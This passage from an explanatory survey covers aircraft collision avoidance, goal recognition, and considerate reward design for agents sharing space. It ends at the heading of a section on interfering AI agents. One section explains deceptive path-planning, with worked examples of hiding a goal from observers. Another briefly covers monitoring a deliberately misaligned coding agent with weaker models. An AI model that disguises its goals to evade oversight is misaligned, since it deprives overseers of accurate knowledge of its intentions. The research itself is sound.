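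In the last row, waiting is better than climbing because the aircraft can still climb a second later if the gap shrinks. TCAS cannot account for this option because it projects a single path for each manoeuvre. According to Katz and colleagues, the real method also waits when a distant intruder is at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. It also gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help.

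### Random movement in place of a hidden goal

CADRL learned its values from neighbours that ran the same network. The ACAS X calculation instead models the intruding aircraft as accelerating up or down at random, with an average acceleration of zero. In this model, the intruder neither helps nor attacks, and the program does not infer where the aircraft is going.

In Julian and Kochenderfer's version, the intruder's vertical acceleration each second is zero with probability 0.5, or an eighth of gravity up or down with probability 0.25 each. For an intruder that starts in level flight, the typical spread in altitude works out to about 50 feet after 10 seconds, 150 feet after 20 and 420 feet after 40. This version therefore represents the intruder's hidden intention as a range of possible positions that widens with time.

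This works best if real intruders' movements look random over such short periods. An intruder with a strong reason to move one way, such as a controller's instruction to descend, does not move randomly. The calculation treats a sustained descent as a run of unlikely accelerations. ACAS X partly makes up for this by looking up the new situation each second, so it reacts once the intruder's vertical rate changes.

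Sensors are a separate source of uncertainty. ACAS X represents its measurements as a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages the table's costs over them. In the toy example with two seconds left, suppose the own aircraft has a 60% chance of being one step above the intruder and a 40% chance of being one step below. A climb then has an average cost of 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 145, or 65.5, compared with 70 for no advice and 92 for a descent, so the system advises a climb. If the chances are equal, climbing and descending each have an average cost of about 79, and waiting is better.

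With several intruders, ACAS X scores each one separately and applies the same worst-pair rule as CADRL.

### A value without a destination

The ACAS X table and the CADRL network both contain values that a program prepared in advance, but those values measure different things. No state variable in the ACAS X table describes where either aircraft is going, so an aircraft in a given encounter gets the same advice whether it is ten minutes or ten hours from landing. The table's countdown measures the time until a possible conflict. Its values reflect safety over roughly the last minute, plus the disturbance to the crew, so they don't estimate the time to a goal.

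An advisory carries a fixed penalty, however much it delays the flight. This is reasonable for airliners, because a short climb or descent leaves them on the same horizontal path and a collision is far worse than any delay. The table also does not cover returning to the planned route. Pilots handle that, and Katz and colleagues list automatic return for unmanned aircraft as a subject of current research.

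The success of ACAS X supports using precomputed values to make quick decisions about a neighbour whose goal is unknown. A time-to-goal check for AI agents would require an agent to estimate how much it is delaying that neighbour, and the success of ACAS X does not show that an agent can do this.

### Testing against recorded traffic

Designers test these systems with encounter models, which are statistical models of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Before developing ACAS X, researchers built new models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates the changes from second to second. If controllers are directing both aircraft, the model links their movements, because an instruction to one often depends on the other.

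The intruders in these tests therefore behave like recorded traffic, not like the simple random intruder that the program used to compute the table. This is a more demanding test than the 2016 comparison of CADRL with ORCA, in which every neighbour used the same method as the agent. The tests still depend on recordings, which may not exist for new kinds of aircraft. In that case, designers have to rely on expert judgement.

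The main measure of safety is how often two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. If the chance of this is one in a billion per encounter, ordinary simulation needs billions of runs to estimate it. Researchers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real flight, then correct the estimate for this oversampling. They also use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a system could fail.

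ACAS X went through 15 months of repeated testing and adjustment. Pilots flew 279 scripted encounters with the version for large aircraft. A nine-month trial on flights across the United States then showed that some of the alerts and tracking methods needed changes. After deployment, regulators continue to collect data on the advisories that aircraft receive.

### Compressing the table and proving it safe

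The table for horizontal turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers have room for only roughly 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table.

The network had to preserve the ranking of the advisories as well as their values. The best two advisories often have nearly equal values, so a small error can change which one the network gives. With an ordinary measure of error, the network gave the same turning advice as the table only 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised agreement to 90% to 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency,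 because it smoothed over jumps between the grid points.

Simulations cannot cover every encounter, so researchers also try to prove that such a network is safe. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of their open climb-and-descend system into about 650,000 small cells. For each cell, a verification program found every advisory the network could give. They then calculated every cell the aircraft could reach in the next second, and repeated this until no new cells appeared. If no reachable cell contains a near miss, the network is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft can move.

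The proof succeeded for an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. It failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, because the network could advise a descent while the aircraft was still climbing on earlier advice, then reverse its advice repeatedly. Blocking a second reversal allowed the proof to succeed. For the system that advises turns, 5% errors in measured position were enough to prevent a proof.

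A more basic limit, which Julian and Kochenderfer note, is that their method cannot guarantee safety against a non-cooperative intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the own aircraft, because the intruder could chase that aircraft into a near miss. Earlier proofs had assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, instead treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices, which may be the worst possible ones. They prove that a safe manoeuvre always exists from certain starting conditions, but again only if the intruder's acceleration stays below a level that the own aircraft can overcome.

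These methods count any possible near miss as a failure, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near miss, which suits a system whose intruders move at random.

Designers could also skip the table and train a network directly through deep reinforcement learning, as CADRL's designers did. This avoids dividing the situation into a grid, but Katz and colleagues warn in their review that such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe. They give no figures to support this judgement, and some of them helped develop ACAS X. Their warning is still worth taking seriously because engineers can check a compressed network against the original table, entry by entry, whereas a network that learned by trial and error has no such table.

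## Can a neighbour's hidden goal be inferred from its behaviour?

ACAS X models an intruder's hidden intentions as random movement, which is workable for the last minute before a possible collision. An agent that can watch a neighbour for longer may be able to infer its destination, which researchers call goal recognition. Much of their work is based on the idea that an agent is probably pursuing the goal for which its behaviour so far is least wasteful. For example, a traveller who has walked past gate 3 at an airport is probably not boarding there.

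### Comparing the costs of plans

The standard formulation comes from Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. The observer needs a list of possible goals and a way to calculate the cost of any plan, such as its length or number of actions. For each goal $g$, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them, written $\bar{O}$. The cost difference is

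$$\Delta(g, O) = c(g, O) - c(g, \bar{O})$$

and the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would behave in this way is

$$P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta\,\Delta(g,O)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects agents to prefer efficient plans. For each goal, the observer multiplies the likelihood of the observed behaviour by the goal's prior probability $P(g)$, which is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and then scales the products so that they add up to 1. The 2010 version tolerates some inefficiency, whereas a 2009 version ruled out every goal for which the agent's behaviour was not perfectly efficient.

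This takes a lot of computation, because the program must solve two planning problems for every goal and start again at each new observation. For movement on a known map, Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, showed that the observer needs only the agent's starting point $s$ and current position $n$:

$$d(g) = c(n, g) - c(s, g)$$

The distance the agent has already covered is the same whatever its goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. Masters and Sardina prove that this formula ranks the goals in the same order as the original, except when the agent's path is optimal for several goals and is the only optimal path to at least one of them.

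Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, turn these differences into probabilities that fall exponentially as the difference grows. With priors and a rationality parameter included, the formula is

$$P(g \mid n) \ \propto\ P(g)\, e^{-\beta\, d(g)}$$

### An example with two goals

Suppose B starts at (0,0) and may be heading for an east goal at (10,0) or a north goal at (0,10). Distances are in metres and there are no obstacles. A initially considers both goals equally likely and sets $\beta$ to 1. It then sees B at (3,0).

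| | East goal | North goal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Distance from (3,0) | 7 | 10.44 |
| Difference, $d(g)$ | −3 | 0.44 |
| $e^{-d(g)}$ | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| Probability | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The probability of the east goal was 0.74 after 1 metre and 0.90 after 2. These figures depend heavily on $\beta$. If A had set $\beta$ to 0.1, the probability at (3,0) would be only 0.59. The right setting also depends on the units, so A can trust the 0.97 only if someone has fitted $\beta$ to how such agents move.

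Even a correct probability of 0.97 for B's goal may not be high enough for A to act on. In the crossing game, where a crash counted as a 100-second delay, A should go first only if the chance that B will also go is below 2%. If B would cross A's path only on its way to the north goal, the remaining 3% chance that B is heading there would still make it better for A to wait.

The method also can't separate goals that lie in the same direction. In the right-angle crossing, B's two possible destinations are on one straight line, one on each side of A's path. Each metre B travels brings it a metre closer to both, so their probabilities stay equal until B stops at the nearer one or passes it. Braking would be an earlier clue, but the formula uses only positions.

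### Costs from a value function

A time-to-goal value function can supply the costs. On a clear path, CADRL's value is the discount factor $\gamma$ raised to the power of the remaining distance, so the cost is $\ln V / \ln \gamma$. The formula then becomes

$$P(g \mid n)\ \propto\ P(g)\left(\frac{V(n,g)}{V(s,g)}\right)^{\beta/|\ln\gamma|}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.97, both goals have a value of 0.737 at the start. When B reaches (3,0), the value is 0.808 for the east goal and 0.728 for the north goal, and the formula again gives 0.97. Because the exponent is about 33, if the network overestimates the east goal's value by just 0.01, that goal's weight is about 1.5 times too large.

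To use CADRL's network in this way, A would enter B as the agent and itself as the neighbour, and try each possible destination for B. A would also have to guess B's preferred speed and heading, which are hidden too. Unlike straight-line distances, the network's values include expected delays from other agents, so a swerve around A need not look wasteful. But they still assume reciprocity, and they reflect collision risk as well as delay.

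The general idea is older than CADRL. By 2011, researchers had used a planner to produce a value function for each possible goal, then computed goal probabilities from those functions.

### Detours and disguises

Suppose B is going to the north goal but walks to (3,0) first. It may want to mislead A, or it may be avoiding a wet floor that A can't see. Either way, A gives the north goal a probability of only 0.03 when B reaches (3,0). After B turns, it has to walk another 2.4 metres before A considers the north goal more likely.

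Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, study how an agent could do this on purpose. It can "show the false" by heading towards a goal it does not want, as B does here. It can also "hide the real" by keeping several goals equally plausible. On this map, B would do that by walking diagonally to (5,5), halfway between the two goals, before turning north-west.

| B's path to the north goal | Length | Lowest probability A gives the north goal | Distance left when it becomes the likelier goal |
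|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 10 m | 0.50 | 10 m |
| Through (3,0) | 13.4 m | 0.03 | 8.0 m |
| Through (5,5) | 14.1 m | 0.50 | 7.1 m |

Disguise costs B extra distance, and it has a limit. Masters and Sardina calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal must be the most probable. For a goal $g$ and one alternative $g'$, it is

$$r = \frac{c(g,g') + c(s,g) - c(s,g')}{2}$$

Here $r$ is (14.1 + 10 − 10)/2, or 7.1 metres, so the path through (5,5) already hides B's goal for as long as possible. If there are more goals on the list, the observer calculates $r$ for each alternative and takes the smallest. The radius is useful for guarding a particular place, since a guard need only watch the area inside it. It is less useful for collision avoidance, because B could cross A's path well before it gets that close to its goal.

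*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extends these techniques from movement to planning tasks in general, so agents can disguise other activities too.

### Poor fit as a warning

The formula divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if the true goal is missing. Suppose B is heading for a west goal at (−10,0) that A has not considered. B moves away from the east goal but gets only slightly further from the north goal, so A concludes that B is going north.

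A could notice the mistake by checking how well B's path fits any listed goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose a rationality measure for this:

$$RM = \max_{g}\ \frac{c(s,g)}{c(s,O,g)}$$

The top of the fraction is the length of the shortest path to the goal. The bottom is the distance B has already travelled plus the length of the shortest path from its current position to the goal. A score of 1 means that B's path so far is perfectly efficient for at least one listed goal.

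| B's position | Probability of the north goal | Rationality measure |
|---|---|---|
| (−1,0) | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| (−3,0) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| (−6,0) | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| (−10,0) | 0.997 | 0.41 |

A becomes more confident that B is heading for the north goal even though B's path fits that goal less well, because the path fits the east goal even worse. Masters and Sardina found similar overconfidence with erratic agents. In one of their examples, an agent zigzags across a grid with three goals. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98, and a few steps later it gives a different goal a probability above 0.99.

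Their remedy is to set $\beta$ to a power of the rationality measure, so that the probabilities even out as the fit gets worse. By the end of the zigzag, the gap between the most and least likely goals is 0.07, compared with 0.58 under the original formula. The remedy works less well for B. If A squares the measure, as they did, A still gives the north goal a probability of 0.73 when B reaches (−10,0). The low value of the measure is a clearer warning than the adjusted probability.

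But a low score can have several causes. An honest B that is 3 metres along its way to the west goal scores 0.74, and so does a B that pretended to head east, turned at (3,0) and walked to the north goal. B might also have changed its mind or gone around an obstacle that is missing from A's map. Masters and Sardina give a similar example of a kitchen where the listed goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. A cook who heats the oven fits none of them and may be baking bread, which is not a listed goal.

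The measure can also miss a problem. B scores a perfect 1 while it pretends to head east. An honest agent with an unlisted goal at (5,0) scores 1 for its whole journey, because it is also on the shortest path to the east goal. Masters and colleagues point out that successful deception may become apparent only after the agent has reached its goal, if ever. A low score can justify keeping more distance or taking a closer look, but it is not evidence of bad intent.

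People also have trouble detecting disguised goals. Masters and colleagues showed 30 people videos of agents with harmless or dangerous goals and asked them to press a button when the behaviour became suspicious. Agents that misled the viewer or kept several goals plausible often delayed suspicion, even when they came close to a dangerous goal. Agents that loitered near a dangerous goal stayed under suspicion longest.

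### Accuracy in tests

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of planning problem. In one, the observer had to identify a network intruder's goal from 15 possibilities. After seeing 10% of the intruder's actions, the observer narrowed the list to 1.8 goals on average, and the right one was always among them. But these intruders followed optimal plans, so the test suited a method that assumes agents act efficiently.

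Later work focused on predicting the agent's goal while it is still moving. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) saved time by reusing earlier calculations and dropping goals that the agent had clearly turned away from. The fastest recent methods do their planning before the agent sets off.

An example is GRPS, from Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*. It prepares sample routes to every goal, then compares the agent's path with them using a path signature, a fixed-length numerical summary of a path's shape. A slower version also aligns the paths in time to allow for differences in speed between the agent and the samples. Tesch and colleagues simulated journeys on maps from the video game StarCraft, using ten maps for tuning and 18 for testing. They compared predictions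 made from one-seventh to six-sevenths of the way along each path.

| Method | Share of predictions that were correct | Computing time during a journey |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning at every observation | 38.7% | about 12,000 s |
| Vered and Kaminka | 42.1% | about 5,900 s |
| Comparison with sample routes (2024) | 47.9% | 0.04 s |
| GRPS | 50.7% | 0.03 s |
| GRPS with time alignment | 53.6% | 20.5 s |

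GRPS is now far faster, and fast enough for a moving robot. Its precision improved less, and the results of each version had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The paper also reports an accuracy of 86.7% for the best version, but this figure appears to count each correctly rejected goal as a success. There seem to have been seven possible goals per journey, and a method that names one of seven and is right 53.6% of the time would score 86.7% on that basis. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the predictions are informative, but nearly half are wrong. On symbolic planning tasks, which have no physical distances, GRPS was right 52% of the time.

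Neural networks can learn to recognise goals from recorded behaviour. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, trained networks on simulated paths with five possible goals. A network that had seen 100 paths on a map predicted goals on that map more accurately than Masters and Sardina's cost-based method. Maynard and colleagues suggest that the simulated agents tended to take the same route to each goal, and that the network learned those routes. A network trained on many maps was right about 20% of the time early in a journey, which is no better than chance.

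An observer can also combine costs with learning. In *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020) gave a network the change, at each step, in the cost of reaching each goal. The network could learn to give less weight to early wandering, which continues to affect the simpler formulas. They trained it on 391 recorded walks by pedestrians outside a shop and tested it on 98 more. They report better accuracy than with costs or a network alone. Tesch and colleagues note that learned methods, including some from 2025 and 2026, still need training data, which an observer may not have for an unfamiliar agent.

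In all of these accuracy tests, the true goal was on the observer's list of possible goals, the agents were not trying to hide it, and the observer had no other task. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, point out that most methods assume the observer can watch continually without any drawback, but a robot with its own work may have to interrupt that work to watch a neighbour. If a robot cannot identify one likely goal in time, it could try to protect many possible goals at once.

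## Can an agent protect others' progress without knowing their goals?

A can avoid getting in B's way without knowing B's destination. It can list B's possible destinations, estimate how its own actions would affect B's journey to each, and prefer actions that leave B well placed to reach them. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning.

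Alamdari and colleagues address side effects, the unwanted changes an agent causes because its reward does not account for them. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee has no reason to steer around a vase, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone. They add one general term to the reward, based on how well others can do afterwards.

In the basic version, A finishes its task before the others start. At every step except the last, A receives its ordinary reward $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. At the last step it receives

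$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which A finishes, $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of value functions that others might have, one for each possible goal, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each. The set may cover ten possible goals of one neighbour or one goal for each of ten neighbours. If A has inferred probabilities for B's goals from B's movements, it can use them as $P(V)$ without settling on one goal.

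The caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ sets how much others' future reward counts compared with A's own, which usually has a weight of 1. At 0, A ignores everyone else. At 0.5, leaving discounting aside, A will give up 1 point if that gains the others more than 2. If each agent loses 1 point per step, this means A will take one extra step if that saves the others more than two. A negative coefficient would train A to harm others, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the method this way.

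A designer can also set a separate coefficient for each neighbour. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent crosses the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 0 and goes around if it is 1. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path, so a high coefficient for one neighbour can harm another.

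### Average, worst case or no worse than before

The formula above uses the average value to others. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a worst-case version, which replaces the sum with the lowest value that any possible goal gives:

$$\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

A no-worse-than-before version compares each value with its level in $s_0$, the state before A started, and gives no credit for improvements:

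$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\left(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\right)$$

Suppose A has been cleaning a room and must decide where to leave a trolley. B will cross the room next, with a 90% chance of heading for the east door and a 10% chance of heading for the north door. The table gives invented travel times for B, in seconds, and the score each version assigns. Lower scores are better, and all three options are equally convenient for A.

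| Where A leaves the trolley | B's time to east door | B's time to north door | Average | Worst case | No worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 10 | 14 | 10.4 | 14 | **10.4** |
| In front of the north door | 6 | 30 | **8.4** | 30 | 12.0 |
| Near the east door | 12 | 12 | 12.0 | **12** | 12.2 |

Under the average version, A blocks the north door. That probably saves B 4 seconds, but it has a 10% chance of delaying B by 16 seconds. Under the worst-case version, A leaves the trolley near the east door, which shortens B's slowest possible journey but lengthens its most likely one. Under the no-worse-than-before version, A leaves the trolley where it was, because A would be penalized for any delay and not rewarded for saving time.

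None of these versions forbids anything, since a large enough gain for A can outweigh the added term. The average version discourages harm to some possible goals only where it exceeds the benefit to others. The worst-case version guards against rare disasters, but it ignores probabilities, so a goal with a one-in-a-thousand chance can decide the outcome. It also fails completely if B can never reach one of the listed goals, because the lowest value then stays the same whatever A does, and A has no reason to protect the other goals. The no-worse-than-before version discourages making any possible goal harder to reach, and is closest to the usual idea of avoiding side effects.

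Alamdari and colleagues illustrate how these versions differ with a doll that several agents want to play with in turn. Under the average version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, the first agent places the doll to shorten the longest walk any other agent would have to make. Under the no-worse-than-before version, the first agent leaves the doll in its original place because moving it would leave one agent worse off.

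### Two agents and one key

In another experiment, two agents acted at the same time. At each step, the acting agent received its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the other agent's reward. This version requires the other agent's reward function instead of its value function.

Both agents started in the same corner of a gridworld, a simulated floor on which agents move one square at a time. Each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There was only one key. The second agent followed a fixed script. If the key was missing, it collected everything else and waited where the first agent could return the key. Every step subtracted 1 point, and the second agent lost 100 points if it could not finish.

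| Caring coefficient | What the acting agent learned to do | Its score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Use the key first, then return it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $90\,\alpha_2$ exceeds 1. If the acting agent also lets the second agent go first, it loses another 8 points and the second agent gains 8, which leaves the total unchanged and is worthwhile only if $\alpha_2$ is above 1.

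The first threshold is low because the penalty for failure is 100 points. If the penalty were only 20 points, returning the key would gain the second agent 10 points instead of 90, and the threshold would rise to 1/10. An agent that gives another's reward a little weight can therefore prevent a large loss, provided it knows that the loss is large.

Too much consideration can lower the group's combined reward. In a separate test, the agents took turns, and the first could also give up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory for the next. As the coefficient rose, the first agent moved from favours that lost it few points, such as returning the key, to favours that lost it many. The combined reward peaked at an intermediate coefficient. Beyond that, the first agent lost at least as many points by helping as it saved the second.

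### What the method takes for granted

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow fixed policies and do not learn. If both agents in the experiment with the key had coefficients above 1, each would prefer the other to go first, and both could wait beside the key. The scripted agent avoided this deadlock because it took the key whenever the key was available.

The method also needs someone to supply the distribution of value functions. Alamdari and colleagues suggest estimating it through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave the problem open. In most of their experiments they trained the other agents first and gave the acting agent the resulting value functions, so the results do not show how well the method works with poor estimates.

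Even correct value functions may not be comparable between agents. If one agent's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, maximizing their unadjusted sum would mostly serve the second agent. Measuring every agent's loss in seconds provides a common unit, but a minute's delay is worse for an ambulance than for a delivery robot.

An agent might also never finish its task, to avoid the penalty for leaving a bad state behind. Alamdari and colleagues prove that never finishing cannot be the best policy if rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward, and the agent has a reliable way to finish.

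An agent that doesn't know others' value functions can use its own to estimate how they are faring. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had a simulated robot estimate how good its situation would be if it swapped places with its neighbour. The robot then chose actions by a weighted average of its own value and this estimate. In a gridworld with a cat, where either could injure the other, robots that gave the cat more weight injured it less often. They also survived for less time at first, since injuring the cat removed the only danger. The approach works only if both agents want similar things. For example, Bussmann and colleagues point out that plugging itself into a wall socket is good for a robot but not for a cat.

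Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, developed this approach for groups in which every agent is learning. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies those predictions to what it sees happen to others. In one of their games, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. Agents using their own predictions kept the apples growing about as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. When two of the five valued apples twice as highly as the rest, agents using their own predictions still shared the rewards more evenly than agents that saw the true ones. But each agent had access to the others' observations and actions during training, which a robot among strangers would not have.

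### Neighbours that exploit a caring agent

Like an agent that always yields at a crossing, a caring agent gives its neighbours a reason to take advantage of it. In the key experiment, waiting lowered the caring agent's score by only 8 points because the second agent was scripted to return the key. If that agent later began leaving with the key, the caring agent would be stranded and score about −123 instead of −33.

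Training beside such a neighbour would prevent this. With a coefficient of 2, using the key first and returning it scores −25 + 2 × (−33) = −91. Waiting for a neighbour that keeps the key scores about −123 + 2 × (−24) = −171, so the caring agent would learn to go first. The danger is neighbours that change after training or that the agent has never met. A coefficient between 1/90 and 1 limits the risk, because the agent still returns the key but never depends on a neighbour to return it.

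When agents care about each other's rewards, the results can be very unequal even if no agent tries to exploit that care. In the apple game, agents that valued each other's true rewards produced the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none and two of the five did 96% of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues made the outcome much fairer by penalising each agent for being ahead of or behind the others, according to that agent's own predictions. Every agent then ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, while the total number of apples was only about 12% lower.

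This remedy failed when each agent could see only part of the map, because the agents misjudged who was ahead. All five agents also trained with the same preference, so the experiment does not show how they would treat a selfish newcomer.

### Preserving options instead of goals

Other methods avoid modelling the neighbours at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for preserving its own ability to do other tasks later. For each possible future task $i$, the value of a state $s$ is

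$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task. This is a time-to-goal value, like the one CADRL learns, but it covers every state the agent might later have to reach. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer complete any task that needs the vase, so its reward falls.

Alamdari and colleagues show that, without discounting, the simplest form of this method is a special case of their own, in which all the value functions belong to the acting agent. This form protects other agents only where they need the same things as the acting agent. For example, an agent that leaves with the only key can still open the factory if it comes back, so it keeps almost all of its own options while its neighbour loses theirs.

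The method can also cause harm, because an agent may interfere with others to keep its own options open. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent took it off the belt. To prevent this, they compare the agent's options with those it would have had by doing nothing from the start, and give it no credit for any additional options. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode in four small gridworlds.

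| Reward added to the task | Taking the sushi | Breaking a vase | Trapping a box in a corner | Trapping boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from exact calculations. When a small neural network replaced those calculations, the agent still caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase, 0.22 with the single box and 0.53 with the coins.

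The choice of baseline also matters for protecting neighbours. Alamdari and colleagues compare the final state with the starting state, so A can lose reward when a third agent blocks B's path, even though A did nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this comparison can miss delayed harm. Once an agent has opened a door and let in wind that will knock over a vase, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

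An agent could also try to preserve its neighbours' options without listing their goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much a bystander's actions influence what happens next. They trained assistants to help one user in 5-by-5 gridworlds and never rewarded them for considering the bystander. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

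Yang and colleagues then tested an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's influence, much like a caring coefficient of 1. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result, and the researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

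### Assigning blame for joint side effects

Agents can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may cause no trouble, but several at once can block the corridor for human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a central monitor that scores the joint harm and divides the penalty among the robots. Each robot then replans alone, with its own task as the first priority and reducing its share of the penalty as the second.

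To set robot $i$'s share, the monitor calculates how far that robot could have lowered the joint penalty $R$ by acting differently while the others stayed the same. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^{*} + R - R_i^{\min}\right), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R$$

where $R^{*}$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $R_i^{\min}$ is the lowest penalty robot $i$ could have achieved, and $B_i$ is its share. Suppose that the joint penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. Robot A could have reduced it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and robot B could not have reduced it at all. Then $b_A$ is 7 and $b_B$ is 5, so A receives 3.5 points of the penalty and B receives 2.5. The robot with more power to prevent the harm pays more, but a robot that could do nothing still pays a substantial share.

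The method worked in three kinds of simulation and on two small wheeled robots making indoor deliveries. The physical robots spent 10% of their time in states that caused side effects, compared with 40% for robots that planned only for their own tasks. Robots using a version of Alamdari and colleagues' reward did even worse, at 47%, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian had adapted that reward for several robots acting at once, so this doesn't directly test the original. Their own method also relies on advantages that strangers would lack, since the monitor starts with a definition of harm and every robot uses the penalty it assigns.

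### Tests beyond small simulated worlds

That 2024 experiment is a rare physical test of these ideas, but it involved only two robots. The caring-coefficient results from 2021 all come from gridworlds. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) restated the proposal for AI agents and suggested further ways to weigh different groups, but added no experiments.

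In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a related method to train a coding assistant to increase its user's control without inferring what the user wanted to build. The assistant learned to complete predictable code and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. However, the assistant served its user, and the study included no bystanders whose work it could have damaged.

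Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted a penalty from side-effect research to code-editing agents. Weaker AI models scored each proposed edit, and the penalty grew with the difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. This restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. The weaker models did not estimate how much an edit would delay anyone else's work.

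## How do AI agents with separate goals interfere with one another?

AI agents working on different tasks already share computers. Cockayne (2026), in *They share a disk*, describes running a dozen agent sessions at once on one machine, all writing to the same disk. Cockayne lost an hour to code changes made by something else, then built a simple alarm to find out which session was disturbing which. Some products now also bring together different people's agents. Paliskara and colleagues mention a food delivery service that lets several people's agents fill one group order, and a workplace chat service that puts coding agents from several companies into the same channels.

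Such accounts show that agents can interfere with each other, but not how often or why. Researchers have therefore begun to run experiments in which they know every agent's instructions and can measure the damage.

### Taking resources from a running task

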